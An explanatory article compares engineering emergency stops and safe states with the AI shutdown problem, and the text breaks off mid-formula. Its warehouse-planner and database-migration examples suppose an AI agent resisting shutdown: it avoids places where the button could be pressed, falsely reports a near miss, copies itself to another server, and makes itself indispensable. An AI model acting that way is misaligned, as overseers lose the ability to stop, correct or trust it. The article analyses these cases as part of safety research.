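# Safe states, emergency stops and the AI shutdown problem

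## What functional safety and the shutdown problem each mean by stopping

Functional safety and the shutdown problem both concern stopping things that might do harm. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers protective controls on dangerous equipment such as presses, chemical plants and trains. These controls usually stop the equipment when something goes wrong. The shutdown problem is the problem of how to build a capable AI system that lets people switch it off. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Engineers have had decades of accidents to learn from, while the shutdown problem got its present form in a short workshop paper in 2015.

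The engineering vocabulary comes mostly from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an IEC introduction, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. A spinning blade is a hazard even in an empty room, but its risk depends on how often people reach towards it and how badly it would cut them.

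Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its protective controls working correctly when needed. IEC gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect the heat or respond to it.

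### A press behind a light curtain

A mechanical power press shapes metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a die. On many presses the operator puts each piece in by hand, so a hand could be caught between the slide and the die as they close. One common protection is a light curtain, a set of beams across the opening that a hand would have to break to reach the die.

*Presence Sensing Devices*, a guide from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes the sequence. The operator inserts the metal and starts the stroke. If nothing crosses the beams, the slide completes the stroke. If a hand breaks a beam while the slide is moving down, the control circuit stops the slide by releasing the clutch, which connects it to the drive, and applying a brake.

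Most of the engineering is in the details of that last step. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Mechanical power presses* requires a brake that engages by itself and needs outside power or force to hold it off, and a clutch that releases if its supply fails. A power cut therefore stops the press. Engineers call this fail-safe design, meaning that a fault leads to the safe state. A failure inside the curtain must also leave the normal stop working, and it must block the next stroke until someone corrects the failure.

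The curtain also has to be far enough from the die that the press stops before a hand can reach it. The Code of Federal Regulations sets this distance by multiplying an assumed hand speed of 63 inches per second by the time the press takes to stop. If a press stops in a fifth of a second, the curtain must be more than 12.6 inches (32 centimetres) from the die.

All this assumes a machine that can stop mid-cycle, and some presses can't. On a press with a full-revolution clutch, the slide cannot disengage until the crankshaft has made a full turn. ICW Group, an insurer, calls light curtains and emergency stops useless on such a press, and US law bars the use of light curtains there. More generally, according to OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a light curtain suits only a machine that can stop before the worker reaches the danger area.

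A safe state is a condition of the equipment, defined in advance, in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. For a press that can halt, it is easy to name: slide at rest, clutch released, brake on. The final draft of the definitions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) describes it only as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, which leaves the designer to work out what that state is. A note adds that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. This is true of an aircraft in flight, but not of a press, which can be left all weekend with its brake on.

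A safety function is a control action that brings a system to its safe state, or keeps it there, when a stated hazard arises. Here the function is to stop the slide if any part of a person enters the light field during the downstroke. The function is limited to the downstroke because US law allows the employer to mute the curtain on the upstroke, when the slide is moving away from the die and the operator may need to feed in new metal. The curtain acts without anyone deciding that there is an emergency. An emergency stop, by contrast, is a device and function that lets a person halt a machine with a single action when danger arises.

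Engineers specify what a safety function must do and how dependably it must do it. IEC illustrates this with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within a second. A risk assessment then sets how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would mean a bruise or an amputation, and on whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. This dependability is called safety integrity, and engineers grade it in four safety integrity levels (SILs).

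### Remove the hazard, then guard against it, then warn

ISO's method for machinery ranks protective measures in a fixed order, and the most preferred ones don't involve stopping. A light curtain, which works by stopping the machine, is a second choice.

The designer begins with inherently safe design, changing the machine itself to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. On a press, this can mean leaving a gap too small for a finger. US law requires no guard or protective device where the opening is a quarter of an inch or less. If hazards remain, the designer adds safeguards such as fixed barriers and light curtains. Warning signs and manuals come last and cover any risk that is left. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, stress that earlier steps take precedence, so a warning sign is no substitute for a feasible guard.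 The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires machinery manufacturers to follow the same order.

The preferred step can reduce a machine's performance. In Adler and Klaes's example of a robot that works beside people, capping the speed and force of the gripper makes the robot safer but worse at its job. A safeguard that slows the gripper only when someone is near would preserve more of the performance, but safety would then depend on a control detecting the person correctly. The more useful and flexible a machine has to be, the more its safety tends to depend on controls of this kind.

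Three standards recur in this work:

- **IEC 61508** is the general standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems carry out, and industries from process plants to nuclear power have their own standards built on it.
- **ISO 12100** supplies the basic terms for machinery and the method for assessing and reducing risk.
- **ISO 13849** covers the design of the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, including their software; ISO (2023) applies it to hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls as well as electrical ones.

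The standards are still being revised. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of IEC 61508, and a draft replacement for ISO 12100 went out for public comment in 2026.

### The shutdown problem

In alignment research, the thing to be stopped is usually an agent, an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The goal is whatever outcome its choices tend to bring about. Researchers often describe a goal with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. If each delivered parcel counts for one point, the agent will choose an even chance of delivering twenty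 parcels or none over a guaranteed eight, because the gamble averages ten points.

None of this requires a machine to have an inner life. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, says that readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things can substitute an agent that acts as if it wanted them, without changing the argument.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what people would need from such an agent if its designers had got its goal wrong. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four conditions as a minimum:

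1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be corrigible too.

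A machine-safety engineer would recognize the third condition, because a press's light curtain must also signal its own failure, but the second condition has no counterpart on a press.

Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and Soares and colleagues studied it as a simple model of other forms. They wanted a case simple enough to write down mathematically, and were not proposing to fit real agents with shutdown buttons. They reported that no utility function they had examined met all their requirements.

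Thornley states the resulting problem in three parts. The task is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Each part rules out a trivial way to satisfy the others. Without the third, an agent that never does anything would qualify, and Thornley points out that if the only stoppable agents are useless, developers may build useful ones that nobody can stop. The second part includes the word "cause" because an agent that preferred being shut down to carrying on would have a reason to get the button pressed, and alarming the people nearby might be the quickest way to do it.

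This requirement is narrower than corrigibility. An agent could meet all three parts and still leave a broken button unrepaired or resist changes to its design. The requirement is also a fallback, because an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted it to, without a separate solution. Thornley argues for the button because building such an agent has proved difficult and may remain so.

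Neither paper contains much about what "shut down" should consist of, although an engineer would have defined that first. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can already specify it, and concede in a footnote that this is unrealistic because defining safe shutdown behaviour is a hard problem in its own right.

### A warehouse robot with a planner

A single machine can raise both sets of worries. One example is a wheeled robot that carries shelves through a warehouse where people also walk. Its motors, brakes and obstacle sensors are conventional, but its movements are directed by a planner, an agent built on a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can write messages and issue commands to other software. The planner reads the day's orders, decides which shelf the robot should fetch and by what route, and can message the staff or file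 a maintenance request. Workers can halt the robot with a button on its body, and a supervisor can shut down the planner with a command to the server it runs on.

The engineer asks whether the stop will work and leave people safe. This includes checking how far the robot rolls after someone hits the button, with a full load on a dusty floor, whether the shelf stays upright under hard braking, and whether the robot comes to rest across a fire exit. A stop can itself do harm, and Adler and Klaes note that a shutdown in the wrong situation may be a safety-critical failure. Once the engineer knows what the stop must do, they still have to work out how often it can be allowed to fail.

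The alignment researcher can assume the brakes work perfectly and still worry that the planner might prevent the stop. Suppose the planner's goal is to complete as many orders as possible before the shift ends. Every minute the robot stands still reduces the number it can complete. The planner might favour aisles where nobody is nearby to press the button, or falsely report to the supervisor that a near miss was a sensor glitch. If it expected a shutdown command, it might start a second copy of itself on another server. The button would still pass every test the engineer ran on it, because no component would have failed.

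Functional safety and the shutdown problem also differ in what is stopped. The button on the robot halts the wheels but leaves the planner running, so it can still send the same route to the next robot. The supervisor's command halts the planner, but a loaded robot may keep following its last instructions unless someone has designed for that case. The two fields also differ in what they count as harm. The machinery standards define harm as injury or damage to health, so a planner that copied itself to another server would not have harmed anyone yet, whereas in the shutdown problem the copying is already a failure.

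### Equipment that can take its stop into account

Machine-safety engineers plan for both human misuse and equipment failure. ISO requires designers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the designer did not intend but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour. IEC (2022) divides dangerous failures into random hardware failures, which come from wear and degradation, and systematic failures, such as those caused by wrong specifications, software errors, human error, electromagnetic interference and faulty maintenance. None of these examples involves a control system that works as built and selects an action because that action makes a stop less likely.

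The omission is reasonable for a press, because whether the slide stops depends on the beam, the clutch and the brake, and nothing in the press represents the light curtain or predicts when a hand will cross it. Some AI systems are similar. Thornley cites MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which almost certainly has no information that people could shut it down and no means of preventing them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Thornley also imagines an agent called Robot that has this information, has a goal, and can interfere with its own off-switch. Its goal therefore partly determines whether it stops.

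Soares and colleagues build this difference into their model. The agent acts, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The probability that they press it depends on the agent's first action. Soares and colleagues agree that simple agents are easy to program to shut down. The problem arises when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Unlike an industrial press, a planner capable enough to run a warehouse can model its stop button.

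## The safe state a stop must reach

An engineer who designs a stop first decides what condition the equipment should end up in. That depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. The warehouse robot is safe with its brakes on in an empty aisle, but dangerous if it blocks a fire exit while people are trying to get out, even though its controller is in the same condition in both cases.

A controller therefore has no safe state of its own. For example, a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat may have one valve that lets in raw material and another that lets in cooling water. If the control system goes dead, the raw material should stop and the cooling water should keep flowing. The engineer fits the first valve with a spring that closes it and the second with a spring that opens it, and compressed air works against the springs during normal operation. When the control signal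 is lost, the springs move both valves to their safe positions, closing the first and opening the second.

### Removing the power

The default on most machines, including the press, is to remove the power and let a spring, a weight or friction stop the machine, so very little has to work at that moment. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a loss of power or signal commonly drives a process plant towards its safe state, although this is industry practice and the process-industry standard does not require it.

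Automatic train brakes work on the same principle. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if a coupling breaks and the pipe separates, the pressure drops and the brakes go on in both sections of the train. Air stored on each vehicle supplies the braking force. This air gradually leaks away, so a crew leaving a train on a slope has to set handbrakes as well.

A whole chemical plant is harder to stop than one of its valves. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and Perez describes how an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, and relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Under US workplace-safety law, a court order halting an imminently dangerous operation cannot exclude the people needed to shut it down in a safe and orderly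 way.

An aircraft can't stop in the air. An airliner that loses all its engines becomes a glider with limited time to find somewhere to land, so designers include a second engine that can carry the aircraft to an airport if one fails. Even just above the runway, the safe response may be to keep flying, because a pilot whose approach is unstable is supposed to climb away and try again.

### A humanoid robot that has to keep its balance

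In August 2026 engineers at Siemens described the same difficulty on a factory floor. For *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot walked between workstations and moved a small cube. The cell had a light curtain across its open side and an emergency stop button. In a conventional cell, either could have cut the power. But a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect, so Ding and colleagues defined the safe state as a balanced standstill, with the motors on and the balancing software running.

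Even with the power on, stopping too sharply can tip the robot too far for it to recover. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if the signal arrives mid-step, it generally has to put its foot down first. The robot's own part of the stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain, from light curtain to standstill, at about 1.1 seconds.

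The light curtain has to be far enough away to allow for that delay, as on a press. The standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so in 1.1 seconds they would cover nearly 1.8 metres, which is more than the short side of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards them during that time.

Ding and colleagues then tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and in all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that fell one time in ten would still complete twelve trials without falling more than a quarter of the time. The researchers left stopping distances and reliability in ordinary work to a follow-up study.

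A bigger obstacle to certification is that the robot stays upright only while its software works. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a pair of switches that cut the power, because they have data on how such switches wear out. Ding and colleagues had no comparable figure for the balancing software, which came from the robot's maker, and the robot's onboard computer had no safety rating. They therefore claimed no safety rating for the complete system. They call the problem the fail-passive gap, because the machinery standards assume a safe state that needs no power to maintain.

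### Cars that stop in the road

Equipment that can't simply stop has to keep working for a while after something breaks. Engineers call equipment fail-operational if it is designed to do this, perhaps in a reduced form. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose object detector briefly loses an object's position. If the object was far enough away for the car's speed when last located, the car can continue for a moment. Otherwise it should brake at once.

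If nobody can correct a fault and the system can no longer operate safely, Poretschkin and colleagues require it to move to a fail-safe state, which they describe as safe but dysfunctional. The developer must specify in advance what that state is, how quickly the move must begin, and how much damage is acceptable along the way. The limit on damage implies that the move itself may cause harm.

For automated cars, the safe state is usually a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when the car can't continue its trip. Its form depends heavily on the setting the car is meant to drive in. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the condition doesn't have to be the one with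 the least risk.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can attain, given the limits of its driving software, from the condition it should attain, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. A car whose software can't find the hard shoulder might only be able to stop in a live lane, even though a competent driver would have reached the shoulder.

Koopman examines a collision in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over and dragged her along the road. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts the distance at about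 20 feet (6 metres). The car could have dragged her up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by stopping the car.

So the car was already stationary when it moved to reach a safer state. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), its cars pulled over after many kinds of collision and stayed where they were after others. The software had misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the corrected version would have kept the car stationary.

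Koopman reports that the outside investigators found no hardware or software failure. The software's model of its surroundings was wrong, and a manoeuvre designed to reduce risk made the injury worse. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging.

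Waiting for confirmation has risks too. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm first. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a spike in these requests delayed the answers, and cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights on.

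Each of those cars had come to a stable stop, but together they added to congestion on streets that fire engines might need. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by getting in the way of emergency crews. In the same article, Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

There were more stoppages in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, describes Waymo's cars getting caught in holiday traffic, and Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic. A car waiting with its systems running drains its battery, and once the battery is flat, the car can't move out of the way.

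In November several more Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded the city's streets, according to a local blog quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A car stopped in rising water is not in a safe state. The industry is still developing terms for such cases. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

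### Three conditions on a safe state

Control theory gives a more exact way to say what these stops lacked. Let *x* be the full condition of the equipment and its surroundings at a given moment. Let *H* be the set of conditions in which someone comes to harm, *O* the set in which the equipment has permission to operate, and *S* the proposed set of safe conditions. Then *S* must meet three requirements:

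1. *S* and *H* have no member in common (*S* ∩ *H* = ∅).
2. From every *x* in *S*, some available action keeps the system in *S*, whatever disturbances the designers have allowed for.
3. From every *x* in *O*, the stop brings the system into *S* within a time *T*, without passing through *H*.

The hazard determines *T*, which on a press is the time a hand needs to reach the die. Control theorists call a set that meets requirement 2 controlled invariant. They define the reach-avoid set of *S* as the conditions from which a system can get to *S* in time while avoiding *H*, so requirement 3 means that *O* must lie inside that set.

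A press with its brake on meets requirement 2 without doing anything. The humanoid meets it only by balancing continuously, and a train on a slope with no handbrakes meets it only until the air leaks out of its brakes. A car parked in a low-lying street does not meet it at all if the designers have to allow for floods.

Requirement 3 limits what the machine may do before anyone stops it. If the warehouse robot travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then slows at a steady rate *a*, it needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 1.2 metres. If dust on the floor halves the braking, the distance rises to 2.2 metres. A robot whose sensors guarantee only 1.5 metres of clear floor is then outside the reach-avoid set, and the engineer has to lower its top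 speed to about 1.6 metres per second. Ding and colleagues likewise suggest limiting the humanoid's walking speed to a range from which it can recover its balance.

The Cruise collision shows a limit of the scheme. When the car came to rest with a person under it, the system was already in *H*. The three requirements don't cover what to do from there, and the software did not detect that the system was in *H*.

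### An agent halted halfway through a database migration

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act uses the engineers' term. It requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state or who may order the halt. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several countries. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume.

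For a software agent, *x* has to include many things outside the agent, such as stored data, queued jobs and messages people have already read. Suppose an online shop has an agent move its customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent works in batches, and after each batch it switches the shop's software to the new table for those customers. It has scheduled a job to delete the old table at midnight, when the move should be finished. A supervisor stops the agent in the afternoon, when it has moved 6 million of the 10 million records.

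The quickest way to stop the agent is to end its process. If each batch is a transaction, meaning that its changes take effect together or not at all, the database will discard the half-written batch. But the midnight job is still in the queue, and it will delete the only live copy of 4 million records. More generally, Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them.

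Withdrawing the agent's permissions leaves it, and any copies that use the same passwords and keys, running but unable to change anything. The deletion may still go ahead, because the scheduler may run jobs under its own account. The agent also can't clean up without its permissions, so someone else has to cancel the job.

The supervisor could instead let the agent finish the current batch or the whole migration. Finishing the batch takes seconds and leaves every record whole in one table or the other. Finishing the migration takes hours, and the supervisor would be relying on an agent they had decided to stop. If they wanted to stop it because it was corrupting records, it could corrupt 4 million more. An agent with a reason to keep running could also claim that almost any amount of further work was necessary for a clean finish.

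Undoing the work is easy inside a single transaction, because the database does it automatically. Reversing 6 million completed changes takes a procedure prepared in advance or a backup, and this morning's backup won't contain this afternoon's orders. If the agent has emailed customers about the change, nothing can unsend the emails. Perez makes a similar point about an agent that sells off an investment portfolio, where unwinding the trades would be slow, costly and incomplete.

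None of these four is enough alone. A workable stop would finish or discard the current batch, cancel the midnight job, withdraw the agent's permissions and leave both tables in place for a person to sort out. The shop could keep serving customers from the two tables in the meantime. Someone has to prepare for this before the migration starts, by keeping the batches small and requiring a person to confirm any deletion the agent schedules. Those restrictions serve the same purpose as the robot's lower speed limit. A software counterpart to the spring on a valve is a permission that expires every few minutes unless a separate program renews it.

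Some harm continues after any stop. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their output takes days to recover.

### Shutdown that does no harm

Alignment researchers have written a related requirement into the definition of a controllable agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a model much like that of Soares and colleagues, in which the agent acts both before and after a human decides whether to ask for shutdown. The agent counts as shut down only if any other agents it has created have shut down too. *U* is the human's utility, with zero as the neutral level. Carey and Everitt call the agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

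- It is obedient, so it always shuts down when the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.
- It is cautious, meaning that E[*U*<sub>shutdown</sub>] ≥ 0. If the agent had to shut down, the expected result for the human would be no worse than neutral.

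Without caution, an obedient agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the migration agent had deleted the old table at the start and held the records in a form that nothing else could read. The shop would lose 10 units of utility if the agent continued and 50 if it were stopped. A vigilant human would let it continue, so the shop would lose 10 units even though the agent had disobeyed nobody.

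When all three conditions hold, the human's expected result is at least neutral. If stopping is better than continuing, the human asks the agent to stop, and it obeys. If the human doesn't ask, continuing must be at least as good as stopping. The expected result is therefore never worse than if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is at least neutral.

Caution is weaker than what an engineer would ask for, because it concerns an average, while Requirement 3 covers every permitted operating state. An agent whose shutdown was usually harmless but ruinous one time in a thousand could still count as cautious. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to such gambles, so whoever writes that function has to solve this problem. They also propose an algorithm that relies on caution and vigilance, and say that its use will depend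 on how well developers can approximate such value-laden concepts.

An agent can also stop on its own. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks, using another model to simulate tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left something important unclear. One was to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

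Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. One did not mention quitting, one said the agent could quit, and one said it must quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action. In the Bitcoin example, an agent told that it could quit noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway, while an agent told when it must quit stopped and asked which address to use.

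A language model scored every run for safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. The firm instruction raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, while permission alone raised safety by 0.17. The effects varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the firm instruction, and its safety score fell slightly.

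The result supports quitting before a risky step, when the agent has not yet changed anything that matters. It gives much less evidence about quitting partway through. Some AI companies' rules also make passivity the default when a model is in doubt, but Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a threat may persist while a system does nothing. The safety score that Bonagiri and colleagues used rates the risk of the commands an agent has carried out. An agent that quit the migration at 6 million records would score worse for any risky command it had already given, but not for leaving the remaining 4 million customers' records in a table due for deletion at midnight.

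## How an emergency stop works, and who triggers it

On most factory machines the emergency stop is a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Pressing it has to bring the machine to its safe state even if a wire has broken or a switch has jammed.

### From the button to standstill

An emergency stop button has two electrical contacts behind it, which stay closed and each carry a small current while the machine runs. Pressing the button drives a rigid plunger that forces the contacts open, which engineers call direct opening action. The force comes from the person's hand because contacts sometimes weld shut, and a spring might be too weak to separate them. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it stops the machine just as pressing the button does.

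The two currents run to a safety relay, which cuts the power to the motor if either current disappears. On larger machines, a safety-rated controller does the same job. The relay acts through two contactors, heavy-duty switches placed one after the other in the motor's supply, so either can break the circuit alone. Ding and colleagues compare their humanoid robot with a Siemens reference design of this type, in which the controller also monitors both contactors. Without monitoring, one contactor could weld shut unnoticed until the other failed as well.

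Once the motor has lost power, the machine coasts to rest or a brake stops it. The button latches in the pressed position until someone twists or pulls it out. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, resetting the button only permits a restart, and a person has to give a separate command to start the machine. This matters because whoever pressed the button may be leaning into the machine to free a colleague, out of sight of the person who releases it. In the humanoid's cell, the operator had to release the button and then acknowledge the stop on a control panel before the robot could move again.

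ISO 13850 also requires the stop to override all the machine's other functions, as Perez notes.

### Stop categories and the span of control

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- In category 0, the control system removes power from the motors immediately.
- In category 1, the motors stay powered while they bring the machine to a halt, and then lose power.
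- In category 2, the motors bring the machine to a halt and stay powered.

An emergency stop may use category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brakes the machine under power and then disconnects it. The choice depends on the machine. Category 1 can be quicker for a heavy saw blade, which may spin for a minute after losing power but which a powered drive can brake in seconds. An emergency stop may not use category 2, which leaves the power on and suits an ordinary pause, because a control fault could set the machine moving again.

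The humanoid doesn't fit this scheme well. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken its balanced standstill to category 1, but they have not established whether or when the robot loses power. If it stays powered while it stands, the stop looks more like category 2.

The designer also has to decide how much equipment each button stops, which ISO 13850 calls the button's span of control. The span is normally the whole machine, but it can be one section or a group of linked machines. In the warehouse, the button on a robot might stop that robot alone, while a button on the wall might stop every robot in the aisle. A narrow span is risky where someone could press the wrong machine's button, or where a conveyor could keep feeding boxes into a machine that has stopped. Widening the span can create new dangers, because stopping some equipment is itself hazardous.

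### Why a machine with a button still needs a guard

An emergency stop supplements other protection and never replaces it, and ISO does not require one on machines where it would not reduce the risk. The main reason is that people take time to react. If a bystander needs one second to notice the danger and press the button, a hand moving at the speed that US press rules assume can travel more than five feet (1.6 metres) before the press begins to brake. Ding and colleagues likewise relied mainly on the light curtain and the layout of the cell for protection, and counted the button as supplementary.

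A light curtain's response time is known, so ISO 13855 can set its distance from the danger much as the US press rule does, with an added allowance. Ding and colleagues give the formula as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

where *S* is the minimum distance, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the total time from detection to standstill. *C* allows for how far someone could reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. For a reaching hand, *K* is 2 metres per second instead of the walking speed of 1.6.

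Suppose a packing machine comes to rest 0.3 seconds after a person breaks the beam. The electronics use part of that time. In the humanoid's cell, the light curtain took 11 milliseconds to respond, the input module up to 10 and the safety controller up to 40. With the same components, the packing machine would have about 0.24 seconds left to brake. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the first term is 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 metres.

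Ding and colleagues calculate *C* in millimetres as 8 × (*d* − 14), where *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If *d* is 30 millimetres, *C* is 128 millimetres and the total distance is about 0.61 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres, so a distance that was correct at installation can become too short as the brakes wear.

A designer has to check these allowances against the current edition of the standard, which ISO published in 2024 to replace the 2010 edition. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, describes the new calculation as more complex. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the packing machine stopped.

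Engineers can't do this calculation for an emergency stop button. *T* would have to include the time a person takes to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, and that time has no upper limit.

### Twenty-two minutes at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, 40, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis, a Boston-area transit station. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. Surveillance video shows more than a dozen people passing him over the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the emergency stop. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died on 9 March.

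Few emergency stops are easier to trigger than an escalator's. La Opinión's *Hombre murió atrapado en una escalera mecánica en Boston* (2026) reports the death of a man trapped in an escalator and quotes the transit authority's reminder that anyone can stop one with the red button at either end. The danger was in plain view, and stopping the escalator would have put nobody at much risk.

Indifference can't be the whole explanation. Perez cites research on public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten, although a fight is not the same as an accident. The two people who pulled at McCluskey saw that he needed help and tried to give it. They may not have noticed the button, or may not have thought they were allowed to stop the escalator.

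The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and Perez reports that this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but we can't tell from one incident. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider just ahead pressed the button, so someone was already within reach of it.

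### Automatic trips and human judgement

In an automatic trip, a sensor takes a reading, such as the pressure in a vessel, and the control system stops the equipment when that reading crosses a preset threshold. The stop doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to act. Automatic trips work only for dangers that somebody thought to measure. Perez mentions a 2004 explosion at a factory in Glasgow, where a corroded underground pipe had leaked gas into a basement that had no gas detector.

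People can recognise a danger that no sensor covers, but they can also explain away a real alarm. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff blamed water collecting in the pipes, a familiar problem. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Training and a clear rule don't guarantee that people will trigger a stop either. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so experience gives pilots little reason to follow the rule. The industry responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. People who supervise automated systems have similar trouble intervening, because they become less vigilant when they rarely have to step in, and they tend to defer to the machine even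 when it is wrong.

How sure a person should be before stopping something depends on what a needless stop would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm a stop would prevent, and *F* the harm a needless stop would do. On average, stopping is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*L* + *F*)

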